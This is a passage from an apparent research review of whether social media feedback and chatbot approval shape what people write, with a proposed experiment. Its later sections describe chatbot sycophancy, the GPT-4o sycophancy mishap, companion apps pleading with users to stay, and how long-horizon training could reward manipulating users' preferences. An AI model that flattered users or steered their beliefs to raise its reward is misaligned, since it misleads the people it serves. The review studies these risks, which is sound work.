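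The analysis adjusted for how much people tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets, so a general boost from popularity can't easily explain the result. The result also held when the researchers used the difference in feedback between outraged tweets and other tweets. This comes close to measuring contingency, although in numbers of likes rather than probabilities. Approval of negative tweets in general was a less consistent predictor. It predicted more negative tweets later among people who had tweeted about Kavanaugh, but not among those who had tweeted about the airline.

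Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a feed that was either mostly outraged or entirely neutral, then chose 30 times whether to share an outraged tweet or a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. Among people who had seen the neutral feed, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each trial. They chose it about 37% of the time at first, and at that rate of increase they would have chosen it about 90% of the time by the last trial.

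In the second experiment, people who had seen the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and moved toward them. A tendency to drift toward livelier tweets regardless of likes would not explain this shift.

The posts people read also influenced their choices. In both experiments, people who had just scrolled through outraged posts were more likely to choose outrage on the first trial, before they had received any likes. Their choices then changed less in response to likes. On Twitter, people in politically extreme networks similarly expressed more outrage and responded less to feedback. They may have learned what was normal by reading, without any reward, just as people pick up a conversation partner's vocabulary.

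The best causal test of how awards affect content comes from an experiment on Reddit. Burtch, He and colleagues first described it in *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty* (2019) and published it as *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022). Over two months, they gave Reddit Gold, an award that users can buy for one another, anonymously and at random to posts by 905 people. Recipients then posted more often and at greater length, and their later posts more closely resembled the awarded post. *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), an abstract about the same experiment, reports finding this resemblance with three different measures of similarity. The effects were strongest among newer members.

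The awards were random, so every post had the same chance of getting one and ΔP was zero. The recipients didn't know this, and would naturally assume somebody had liked that particular post. The award may have strengthened whatever they had just done, as Skinner believed food did with his pigeons, or the recipients may have drawn a sensible conclusion about what readers wanted. An award may also attract other readers, whose comments keep the author on the same subject.

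Cheng and colleagues looked for a broader change in content, using a program that predicted a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone. If votes teach people to write what a community likes, the predicted share should rise after their comments are upvoted. The predicted share did not change consistently after upvotes, and it fell after downvotes. Ten years later, *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a study of Reddit, still noted a lack of evidence that positive feedback improves what individual users do.

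Feedback can also affect content by changing where people post. In *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are* (2014), a model of behavior on Reddit, users who got more replies in one community were more likely to take part there again. Someone who gets replies about politics but none about gardening may end up writing mostly about politics, even if she doesn't change how she writes about either topic.

### Popular subjects and people who leave

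Approval and later posts can be correlated even if approval has no effect on anyone. A popular subject may attract both approval and posts, and people who get no response may leave. The table shows how well each study design accounts for these possibilities.

| Evidence | What changed | Rules out popular subjects? | Rules out departures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindström, records | Timing | No | Yes |
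| Lindström, experiment | Timing | Yes | Yes |
| Jiang, experiment | How often people answer | Yes | No, returning is part of the effect |
| Cheng, records | How often people post, and worse text after downvotes | Partly | Partly |
| Brady, records | Amount of outrage | Partly | Partly |
| Brady, experiments | Choice of tweets | Yes | Yes |
| Burtch, experiment | How often people post, and similarity to the awarded post | Yes | Partly |

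Someone on holiday in Rome may post photographs every few hours and get more likes for them than for pictures of the office. Lindström and colleagues compared people with their own usual level, but had data only on post times and likes, not on what the pictures showed. Turner and colleagues simulated users who ignored likes and found that, unlike real users, they didn't post faster after an unexpectedly popular post. But the simulation didn't include events like holidays, which could increase both posting and likes.

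The research on outrage has the same problem, because a scandal can earn someone's angry tweets many likes on Monday and still make that person angry on Tuesday. Brady and colleagues adjusted for the past week's outrage and, in a further analysis, for events that affected everybody on a given day. These adjustments don't account for quarrels confined to one person's circle. The matching by Cheng and colleagues leaves more room for error, because their program's predictions correlated only weakly (0.22) with the actual votes. Two comments that it rated as equal could differ in many ways that mattered to readers.

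A community can change because some members leave, even if the rest stay the same. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, people who got no feedback were the most likely to leave. Suppose a forum has 50 angry members and 50 calm ones, and angry comments get most of the replies. If 10 angry members and 30 calm ones leave, the angry share rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody has become angrier.

Users leaving may even have contributed to the Reddit result, although the awards were given at random. The similarity between someone's earlier and later posts can be measured only if they post again, and an award may bring back some people who would otherwise have left. If these are newcomers with a single interest, the average similarity would rise even if no one changed what they posted about.

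### Seeking approval on purpose

None of these designs shows that reinforcement went unnoticed. Users can see the number of likes next to a post, and many try to increase it. Stack Overflow users need upvotes to earn privileges such as editing rights, and some Instagram users have money at stake. Brady and colleagues told participants to learn what their new network liked and offered a possible bonus for getting more likes, so those participants were deliberately working out what was rewarded, like the people in many of the older conditioning experiments.

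Cheng and colleagues, Burtch and colleagues, and Jiang used records of behavior, which can't show whether users changed what they did deliberately or without noticing. A user who decides to write another angry tweet because the last one did well leaves the same record as one whose habits have shifted without her noticing.

Lindström et al. and Brady et al. could have questioned the participants in their experiments, but neither paper describes a test of awareness. Brady et al. leave it to future research whether users know how much influence platform designers have over outrage, which is a different question from whether users know which of their own tweets earn the most likes.

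They also suggest recruiting social media users who agree to let researchers vary their feedback at random. Such an experiment could include the awareness questions that the two-button experiments left out, and it would test people as they normally use social media.

### How a feed differs from a chatbot

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) compare social media feeds with conversational AI. In both, a service observes what the user does, infers something about the user, adapts what it presents and receives another response. They offer this comparison as a conceptual guide to what researchers should investigate, not as evidence that the two have equally strong effects.

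On social media, approval comes from many people who want different things, so a gardening forum and a political network will encourage different behavior. The same chatbot talks to millions of people, and if it praises moral opinions more than questions about economics, it may do so for most of them. Its influence could therefore be more uniform than that of social media, even if the effect on each person is small.

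But a chatbot's approval may also matter less to users, because it adds nothing to their public reputation. Using the Stack Overflow data, Jiang estimated that if people no longer cared about recognition and the satisfaction of sharing with others, the share willing to contribute would fall to 26% of its usual level, compared with 84% if they instead stopped caring about privileges.

Feedback also arrives more slowly on social media than from a chatbot. Likes accumulate over hours, and Turner and colleagues merged posts made within five minutes of each other, partly because the first would have had little time to collect any. Cheng and colleagues found that in about 20% to 30% of cases, the share of upvotes on a comment was still more than one percentage point from its final value when its author posted again. A chatbot normally replies before the user writes the next message. This should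 make it easier for praise to reinforce what the user has just written, but also easier for the user to notice the connection.

Privacy probably makes the connection harder to notice in a chatbot conversation. Social media users can compare the likes on their own posts and see which of their friends' posts do well. A chatbot user sees only the replies to her own messages, and praise in a sentence is harder to add up than likes. She can't easily tell whether the assistant would have been just as complimentary about something else, or to someone else.

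A chatbot can also do more than approve or stay silent. Li and colleagues note that it can write a new argument in response to a user's latest objection and, if the service has memory, carry what it infers about her into later conversations. They suggest that this could make what a user sees next depend more closely on what she says, but they call this a hypothesis about design. It is difficult for outsiders to test because usually only the user and the provider can see a chat, whereas anyone could read the tweets that Brady and colleagues analyzed.

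## Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot

Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, which avoids many of the problems with social media records. These experiments show that chatbots change the words people use and sometimes their judgments. It is less clear that the chatbot's approval causes these changes, because in most of the experiments approval didn't depend on what kind of thing participants said.

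### Picking up a chatbot's words

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, revised 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot. In each of 12 rounds, the player saw six pictures and the chatbot described one. The player guessed which one, learned whether the guess was right, and then described the correct picture aloud. The researchers had chosen 18 pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". Each player's game used nine of the pairs, and the chatbot used only one word from each.

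After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures for an imagined future player, without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. During the game, the figures were 61% and 17%, so most of the effect persisted after the break. The chatbot's synonym was chosen at random for each player, so ordinary preferences for one word or the other can't explain the difference.

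This is lexical alignment and not reinforcement, because hearing a word was enough for players to adopt it, and nothing good or bad followed from their own choice of words. The feedback told them whether they had picked the right picture, and they received it before describing the picture. Someone who said "mug" got the same result as someone who said "cup", so ΔP for the choice of word was zero. For the game to test reinforcement, the chatbot would have to avoid both words and praise only descriptions that contained a chosen one of the two.

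To find out whether players had noticed, the researchers asked, "Have you noticed anything about the language of the chatbot?" Only 15 people (3%) mentioned its vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues conclude that the influence was implicit. They may be right, but the answers to one open question are weak evidence. The question was about the chatbot's language, not the player's own. Someone who thought "I'll say mug, since that's what we've been calling it" would have nothing odd to report, because "mug" is an ordinary word. The players were also describing pictures for somebody who would play the same game, so they had a good reason to keep to the established names on purpose.

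Deliberate comparison may weaken the effect. In the final task, players saw both synonyms and chose the one they preferred, and they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. In their free descriptions, they chose the chatbot's word in about 72% of the cases where they used either one (58 out of 81, if few people used both). Players should also have been asked during the final task which word the chatbot had used and whether that had affected their choice. The case for unnoticed influence would be much stronger if players used the chatbot's words without being able to recognize them.

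Yakura and colleagues also looked for ChatGPT's influence in 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted talk. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more than people do. The researchers estimated how often podcasters would have said it without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, science and technology podcasters said "delve" about 44% more often than this estimate. The excess was about 30% in business and education podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts.

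Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and eventually fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology and 35% below it in a general sample of podcasts. Less exposure to the word can't easily explain a fall that deep, because GPT-4o, which became free to use at about the time of the peak, still overused it. When GPT-4o revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" were about 40 times higher than in the originals. People who simply picked up what they read should still have been saying it more than before ChatGPT. Some speakers probably avoided the word because it had become notorious as a sign of AI writing. GPT-5 uses it less than people do, which may account for part of the later decline.

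"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" also became more common after the release and have stayed that way, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI. If so, public attention can undo this kind of influence, but only for the words that attract it.

### Agreement and decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that agrees with everything makes people more extreme. The study involved about 1,500 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, including how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest and what a company will earn. Each person made ten of the decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one before deciding.

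The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning, and the assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when it supported that leaning than when it opposed it. For the more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean toward generosity send a stranger $2.00 on average and people who lean the other way send $0.60, a gap of $1.40. If the gap is $1.20 among people who chatted first, the chat has reduced polarization.

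In the experiment, the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The narrowing was significant at the 10% level in 10 of the 30 decisions, and one decision showed significant polarization. If chatting had no effect on any decision, chance would produce about 1.5 significant results in each direction, so the one polarized decision is consistent with chance. Yet 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that the assistant would polarize choices.

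This is probably because people learned something. They had probably already thought of some reasons for their own leaning, so the 38% of considerations that favored the other side may have been more informative than the rest. When a decision had a correct answer, chatting with the ordinary assistant made people's choices more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

Greater sycophancy weakened the depolarizing effect, but choices after a chat with the more sycophantic assistant were not significantly more polarized than choices without a chat (p = 0.34). This result does not rule out a small effect in either direction.

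The experiment provides little evidence about reinforcement. The assistant encouraged whichever leaning a person announced, so its approval could not favor generosity over thrift. Each person also made each decision only once, so there was no repeated behavior that could become more frequent. The experiment is good evidence against the separate worry that ordinary levels of flattery push people further in the direction they were already going.

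Participants knew that the chatbots might differ in style, but not that they differed in sycophancy. When asked about AI at the end, some participants named flattery as a drawback of AI tools. The chats' effect on these people's choices did not differ significantly from the effect on other participants' choices. Knowing in general that chatbots flatter may therefore offer little protection, although these people may not have needed any.

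### Advice about quarrels

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a different Cheng from the one who studied comments on news sites). In its most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done about as readily as commercial models do, and the other did not. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

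Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in quarrels from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. Each read one reply, which either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. The effects were larger than in the live chats. Willingness to repair the relationship was 21% to 28% lower after the sycophantic reply, compared with 10% there.

These results look like the opposite of Conlon and Schwardmann's, but both could easily be true of the same chatbot because the two papers make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with nonsycophantic ones and had no group that got no advice. The difference they found could arise because flattery made people stubborn, because criticism made them contrite, or both. Conlon and Schwardmann's two assistants differed in the same direction, with the more sycophantic one leaving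 people closer to their original leanings. Only the comparison with no chat at all showed the ordinary assistant pulling people away from those leanings.

The topic may also matter, because someone choosing an investment probably wants to get it right, while someone describing a quarrel may want to hear that the other person was at fault. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe an experiment by Rathje and others on four divisive political issues. Standard models did not change people's attitudes, but models that were more openly sycophantic, or openly the opposite, sometimes did.

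In the advice experiments, people may have felt less inclined to apologize because the chatbot didn't remind them of the other person's side of the quarrel, rather than because it expressed approval. A preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Separating the two explanations would require replies that contain the same considerations and differ only in how approving they are.

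Cheng and colleagues tested whether people discount flattery when they know it comes from a machine. They told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, but this made no significant difference to the reply's influence. The sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, possibly because they didn't recognize the flattery. But people who have just heard that they were right have a motive to call the adviser objective, so their opinion of the adviser may be a result of the flattery's influence.

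Participants' preferences also differed between the experiments. According to the preprint, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people prefer an agreeable adviser to one who tells them they are wrong, but tire of one who does little except agree.

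### Later conversations and longer use

A chatbot's agreeableness can carry over into how people talk to one another. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* describes an experiment in which 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then by text with a person who disagreed with them. The researchers coded each exchange with that person.

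| Chatbot's behavior beforehand | Changed their stated position after the chatbot | Later exchanges in which they expressed agreement | Later exchanges in which they expressed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with them | 9 of 27 | 49% | 12% |
| Gave both sides | 9 of 29 | 39% | 11% |
| Disagreed with them | 16 of 27 | 31% | 14% |

Students who had talked to the agreeing chatbot later said things like "you make a good point" more often. The chatbot hadn't rewarded them for being agreeable, since it agreed with whatever they said. They more probably picked up its manner, as Yakura's players picked up a chatbot's words, or were in a better mood. Each group had fewer than 30 students, with about six exchanges per student, so a few unusually agreeable people could have accounted for much of the difference. The chatbot's agreement also didn't noticeably harden students' opinions. About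 a third of these students changed their position, as did about a third of those who heard both sides.

Most of these experiments lasted less than about an hour. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a second had a summary of a survey the participant had filled in, and a third had no personal information.

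People felt closer to the chatbot and considered it more competent as the days went by, and personalization made no significant difference to either trend. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes to repeated exposure, but they had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day.

One result is closer to an unnoticed change in behavior. The researchers counted how many pieces of personal information people disclosed. The count rose by about 0.16 per session with the version that had no personal information and by about 0.25 with the version that remembered, which adds up to about 0.6 and 1.0 more disclosures by the fifth session than in the first. Yet the two groups did not differ in how deep and intimate they rated their conversations.

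Reinforcement is one possible reason. A chatbot with a memory can return to something the user disclosed the day before, so disclosure has a consequence that it lacks with a chatbot that has no memory. But a question about a user's sister can prompt another fact about her even if the question doesn't reward the earlier disclosure. The evidence is also tentative. The faster rise was an exploratory finding, and the researchers did not correct for the many outcomes they tested. The difference in the average number of disclosures just missed significance (p = 0.052). The contrast with the ratings is less striking than it looks, because someone can disclose more facts without the conversation becoming more intimate.

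Longer use may also change whom people turn to. After the five days, people who had used the version with a memory, or the one without personal information, were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those who had used the survey-based version did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and others in which longer exposure to sycophantic advice reduced people's satisfaction with their human interactions. If a chatbot reinforces anything here, it is the habit of going to the chatbot rather than a particular topic or opinion.

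### Flattery that people notice

Outside the laboratory, many users have noticed that chatbots flatter them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on posts and comments that 54,014 users wrote on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. People complained about replies that opened by calling their question "beautiful" or "perfect". Some compared ChatGPT's answers with Claude's or Gemini's, and others noticed that ChatGPT reversed its position when they rephrased a question.

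A few users ran small experiments. One, who was relying on ChatGPT to build a startup, proposed deliberately bad ideas, and ChatGPT endorsed those too. This in effect tested whether its praise depended on the quality of the ideas. Other users pretended to be somebody else to see whether the assessment changed.

Such a test doesn't show whether praise depends on the topic. Someone could establish that ChatGPT praises bad business plans as warmly as good ones without discovering that it praises moral reflections more than either. Users would have to compare the praise they get on different subjects to discover this, and those who are mainly irritated by flattery have little reason to do so.

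The researchers found these posts by searching for 73 words related to flattery and agreement. People who never noticed anything would not have written about it, so the posts can't be used to estimate what proportion of users notice.

### Replies that depend on what the user does

A few companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, answer a goodbye with a plea to stay or a hint that there is something left to tell. If the user then stays for another ten minutes, that is a reaction to what the app has just said rather than reinforcement, even though the app's reply was contingent on the goodbye.

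Reinforcement would change how the user behaves in later conversations. If she enjoyed the chatbot's pleas to stay, she might say goodbye more often or earlier. If she disliked them, she might say it less often, or close the app without saying it, since that spares her the guilt. A study that measures only how long people stay after one goodbye can't distinguish these outcomes. The pleas are also hard to miss, so users would probably know that saying goodbye triggered them.

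*If You Ask Nicely* (Lange, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 20 people used a fictional voice assistant called Eliza, which refused requests it classed as impolite. Participants said "please" significantly more often as a result. They were well aware of the rule, and many objected afterwards that Eliza had no right to demand politeness.

Williams, Grollman and colleagues (2020) recount in *Excuse Me, Robot* that Amazon first developed a similar rule for its assistant, Alexa, which would fulfill children's requests only if they said "please". After hearing that this would probably backfire, Amazon had Alexa praise people for saying "please" and "thank you" instead. Amazon has therefore already released a conversational system whose approval depends on particular words. Williams and colleagues give no data on whether the praise worked, and they suspect that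 it would teach the word without the courtesy. "Please play the song" is still an order, and requests that begin with "please" tend to be less polite than others. The old experiments on plural nouns had a similar problem, because the rewards strengthened words with a certain sound.

In their own experiment, Williams and colleagues varied what users had to say before a request, not what came after it. Thirty students placed four food orders with a robot, and had to begin by saying either "Hey, Pepper" or "Excuse me, Pepper". Those who said "Excuse me" made an average of 3.7 indirect requests, such as "could you bring me a cheeseburger?", while the others made 2.3. The evidence is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.49. But if the effect is real, how a sentence starts can change users' phrasing without any difference in reward.

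*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether children carry a habit learned from a voice assistant into conversations with people. The assistant occasionally began speaking very slowly, and it returned to normal speed when the child said "bungo". Hefferline had shown, by interrupting noise, that ending an annoyance can reinforce behavior, as a reward can. Of the 22 children, 68% later said "bungo" to a parent who was talking slowly, and 55% did so at home. Only 18% said it to a researcher they didn't know.

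A verbal habit can therefore carry over from conversations with a machine to conversations with family members, though these children seem to have understood what they were doing. The assistant had told them about the word at the start, and many of them used it with their parents as a joke. The study also had no comparison group for whom "bungo" did nothing, so the instruction alone could have produced the habit, without any reinforcement.

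### The missing experiment

A search for an experiment in which a chatbot's approval covertly depended on one kind of message found none, though one may exist. It would not need any new technology. Suppose that people spend ten minutes a day discussing short news stories with an assistant. Each story raises both moral and practical questions, and a program classifies every message as mainly moral or mainly practical. The first week has no praise and provides the baseline. Then the researchers randomly divide the participants into three groups:

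- **Contingent approval.** The assistant adds an approving sentence after 75% of moral messages and 10% of practical ones, the same rates as System B in the example at the start.
- **Noncontingent approval.** Each person has a partner in the first group and gets approval at the same points as that partner, whatever they write.
- **Neutral.** The assistant answers without approval.

Participants in the comparison group are paired with partners in the contingent group because a fixed rate of approval, though simpler, would soon differ from the contingent group's rate. System B's rule gives approval after 75% of moral messages and 10% of other messages. When 40% of messages are moral, this produces 36 approvals per 100 messages. If the moral share rises to 60%, it produces 49. With a fixed rate, the contingent group would therefore get more approval than the comparison group just when the effect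 appeared.

The approving sentence could be as general as "That's a thoughtful way to look at it." The rest of each reply should come from a model that isn't told which group the person is in. Off-the-shelf models are unsuitable because their own praise may already favor moral topics, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did. Praise in the supposedly neutral group could then also depend strongly on the topic. The researchers would have to remove such praise and check the transcripts for any that remained.

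After two weeks, the assistant would start approving of practical messages instead. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the share of moral messages.

| Explanation | Contingent group | Noncontingent group | Neutral group | Contingent group after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Rises | Little change | Little change | Falls below baseline |
| Approval of any kind makes people more willing to moralize | Rises | Rises | Little change | Stays up |
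| People adopt the assistant's vocabulary | Rises | Rises | Rises | Stays up |
| The news becomes more controversial | Rises | Rises | Rises | Depends on the news |

If people work out the rule and follow it on purpose, the result will look just like the first row, and only the awareness test can distinguish the two cases.

The number of participants needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If the change in people's share of moral messages has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, they would need about 140 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. For a two-point difference, they would need about 880 in each group. Akbulut and colleagues kept about 90% of their participants through five daily sessions, but this kind of study would last five weeks and lose more. If approval keeps talkative people from leaving,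 the groups will differ for reasons unrelated to reinforcement, so the researchers should compare who drops out of each group.

The awareness questions should begin with the least revealing and become gradually more specific, with no chance to go back and change an answer:

1. What influenced what you chose to write about?
2. Did you notice any pattern in how the assistant responded?
3. Has the share of your messages about moral questions changed since the first week?
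4. Here are two new messages. Which would the assistant be more likely to approve of, and how sure are you?

The fourth question should come in 20 versions, because people may have a feeling for the pattern that they can't put into words. Someone who is guessing has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, but someone whose slight feeling for the pattern makes them right 60% of the time would still reach 15 only about 13% of the time. An individual's score can therefore identify people who clearly know the rule, but it can't show that someone knows nothing about it. The group average is more sensitive, since with 140 people answering 20 questions each, even an average of 52% would be about two standard errors above chance.

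If the researchers asked these questions halfway through, people would answer before they forgot, but they would also learn what to look for. At each stage, the researchers could question a different random subset of each group and exclude those people's later messages from the main analysis. People in the noncontingent group should answer the questions too, for comparison.

Finally, regression to the mean makes it unsafe to call people unaware just because they scored low. It would be better to select people using half of the prediction questions and check their knowledge with the other half. If they were at chance on the second half too, and their messages had still followed the approval when it switched, that would be good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce what users write about without their noticing.

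## How a chat system could come to reinforce selectively

The researchers in that experiment would build a preference for moral messages into the assistant on purpose. For an ordinary chatbot to reinforce selectively, something else has to make its approval depend on what people write. Training might do this by accident. Optimization over many turns might do it because influencing users raises the system's score. An operator might also tell the model what to reward. The evidence on these possibilities consists of arguments, simulations and one well-documented mishap at OpenAI, and nearly all of it concerns how systems behave rather than how users respond.

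### Approval of nearly everything

If chatbots approve of everything, their approval can't favor one kind of message over another. Compton and Nagendran think that current chatbots come close to this because of how companies train them. The raters who compare replies have no particular reason to consider how other people would react to a user's behavior, so they tend to pick the agreeable reply. Training on their choices then pushes the chatbot toward whatever causes the least friction. In one of their examples, a user tells the chatbot that it didn't do a good job, and it apologizes and thanks the user for pointing it out, whereas a colleague would more likely ask what was wrong.

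Compton and Nagendran worry that people, especially adolescents, will learn too little from such replies about how their behavior affects others. This is almost the opposite of the worry that chatbots will shape users selectively, but both could be justified, because approval can depend on the subject without depending on how well someone behaves. Suppose an assistant praises 80% of moral messages, whether thoughtful or glib, and 10% of practical ones, whether careful or careless. Within either subject, ΔP for quality is zero, but ΔP for moral content is 0.70. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a gap of this kind between moral reasoning and economics when they measured Claude Sonnet 4.6's excess praise.

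Approval also comes in degrees. An assistant might call every question a good one, but write three attentive paragraphs about a moral dilemma and two lines about a spreadsheet. Counting compliments would give a ΔP of zero. If detailed attention is the reinforcer, though, ΔP could be close to 1, even if the assistant writes more only because the dilemma needs a longer answer. A user who only wanted the spreadsheet formula may still prefer the two lines.

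Refusals depend on content by design. If a chatbot refuses a request and then grants it when the user says it is for a novel, it rewards the second phrasing. Users probably notice this, because a refusal is obvious and they are trying to get around it. They may be less likely to notice that the chatbot adds a mild warning on some subjects and not others.

Compton and Nagendran want to make chatbots more contingent by adding a second model that predicts the social consequences of each possible reply, such as whether it would make someone defensive, and by judging the system on how whole conversations develop. Such a chatbot would shape its users much more effectively than present ones do, and they acknowledge that people might learn to please it instead of one another. But their sample replies include the reason for the praise, as in "That repair is effective because it names the impact without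 overexplaining." A user who reads that knows what earned the compliment, so the reinforcement would hardly go unnoticed.

### A preference that nobody intended

Raters may prefer a warm reply when someone confides in the chatbot and a brisk one when someone asks about tax. Each choice is sensible, but a model trained on thousands of them will praise confidences more than tax questions, and users who respond to praise may start confiding more. Nobody at the company would have decided on this. This is a guess about how such a preference could arise. Vennemeyer's figures show that one model had a preference, but not where it came from.

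Memory could add a preference that differs for each user. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes a loop in which a chatbot adapts to the subjects a user pursues while the user adapts to the chatbot, until their conversations become routine and cover a narrower range of subjects. A chatbot that remembers six of the woman's moral dilemmas can respond more insightfully to the seventh than to her first question about gardening. The paper has no data on how often this happens. It also notes that companies update models without telling users, so a chatbot's preferences could change overnight.

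The best-documented case of unintended approval is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

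OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. A small group of users had tried the new version before its release and liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the other results were good.

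So a company can change how approving its chatbot is without meaning to, and its tests can miss the change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. But neither account breaks the flattery down by subject. If the update made ChatGPT flatter people about everything, it may even have reduced the contingency, just as praising other messages more would in System B. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

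OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. It also said it would revise how it uses feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings. According to *Are you the customer, or the product?*, an explainer from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, the signals that go back into training include ratings, whether people continue a conversation and whether they return the next day. LawZero cites research on the technique but doesn't list which companies use which signals or how heavily they weight them. Whether a system would gain by changing its users depends heavily on those details.

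### What a longer horizon rewards

The horizon of a training objective is how far into the future it counts rewards. With a horizon of one turn, training scores each reply only by the user's immediate reaction. A longer horizon also credits the reply for what happens in later turns, including any effect the reply has on the user's behavior.

Suppose the woman asks for a spreadsheet formula and mentions in passing that her boss takes credit for other people's work. The assistant can give only the formula, or it can also praise her sense of fairness. The praise is slightly distracting, so she rates that reply a little lower, but it also makes her next message more likely to be about a moral question. Assume that replies to moral messages get an average rating of 0.9 and replies to practical ones get 0.5, perhaps because a formula, unlike sympathy, can fail.

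| | Formula only | Formula and praise |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for this reply | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Chance that the next message is moral | 20% | 40% |
| Expected rating next turn | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 |
| Total over two turns | 1.38 | 1.41 |

Under a one-turn objective, the plain formula scores 0.80 and the praise scores 0.75, so training favors the plain formula. The reply to her next message is optimized separately, and the earlier reply gets no credit for having prompted that message. Under a two-turn objective, the plain formula scores 1.38 and the praise scores 1.41, so training favors the praise. Good ratings are easier to get when replying to moral messages, so the system scores higher if she writes more of them, even though nobody has told it to make her write about morality.

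The advantage grows with the horizon. If the praise had a lasting effect, the system would lose 0.05 once and gain 0.08 on every later turn, for a net gain of 0.67 over ten turns. If the praise raised the chance of a moral message only from 20% to 25%, the gain would be 0.02 per turn, and the system would need three later turns to make up the loss. The evidence about people makes only weak effects plausible, so praise would matter mainly to systems with long horizons.

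A system rewarded for continued use would favor whatever keeps people writing. In the chat logs described earlier, conversations went on longer after romantic messages than after others. If romance causes some of that difference, a system rewarded for long conversations could increase its reward by encouraging romance. If no subject keeps people writing longer than any other, the same reward would still favor getting people to write more, but it would not favor particular content.

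In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed the general problem. Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, change in response to what the system does, and asked which behavior would earn the most reward.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores 100. The running total is −100 after one step, zero after two and 100 after three. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore doesn't show Bob the theories, while one that looks at least three steps ahead converts him. It does this even though its objective, which judges every moment by what Bob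 wants at that moment, sounds respectful.

Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for a simple case, in which a person can have only two sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward than the system could ever get from the old ones, changing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. This holds however large the initial loss of reward is, because that loss happens only once.

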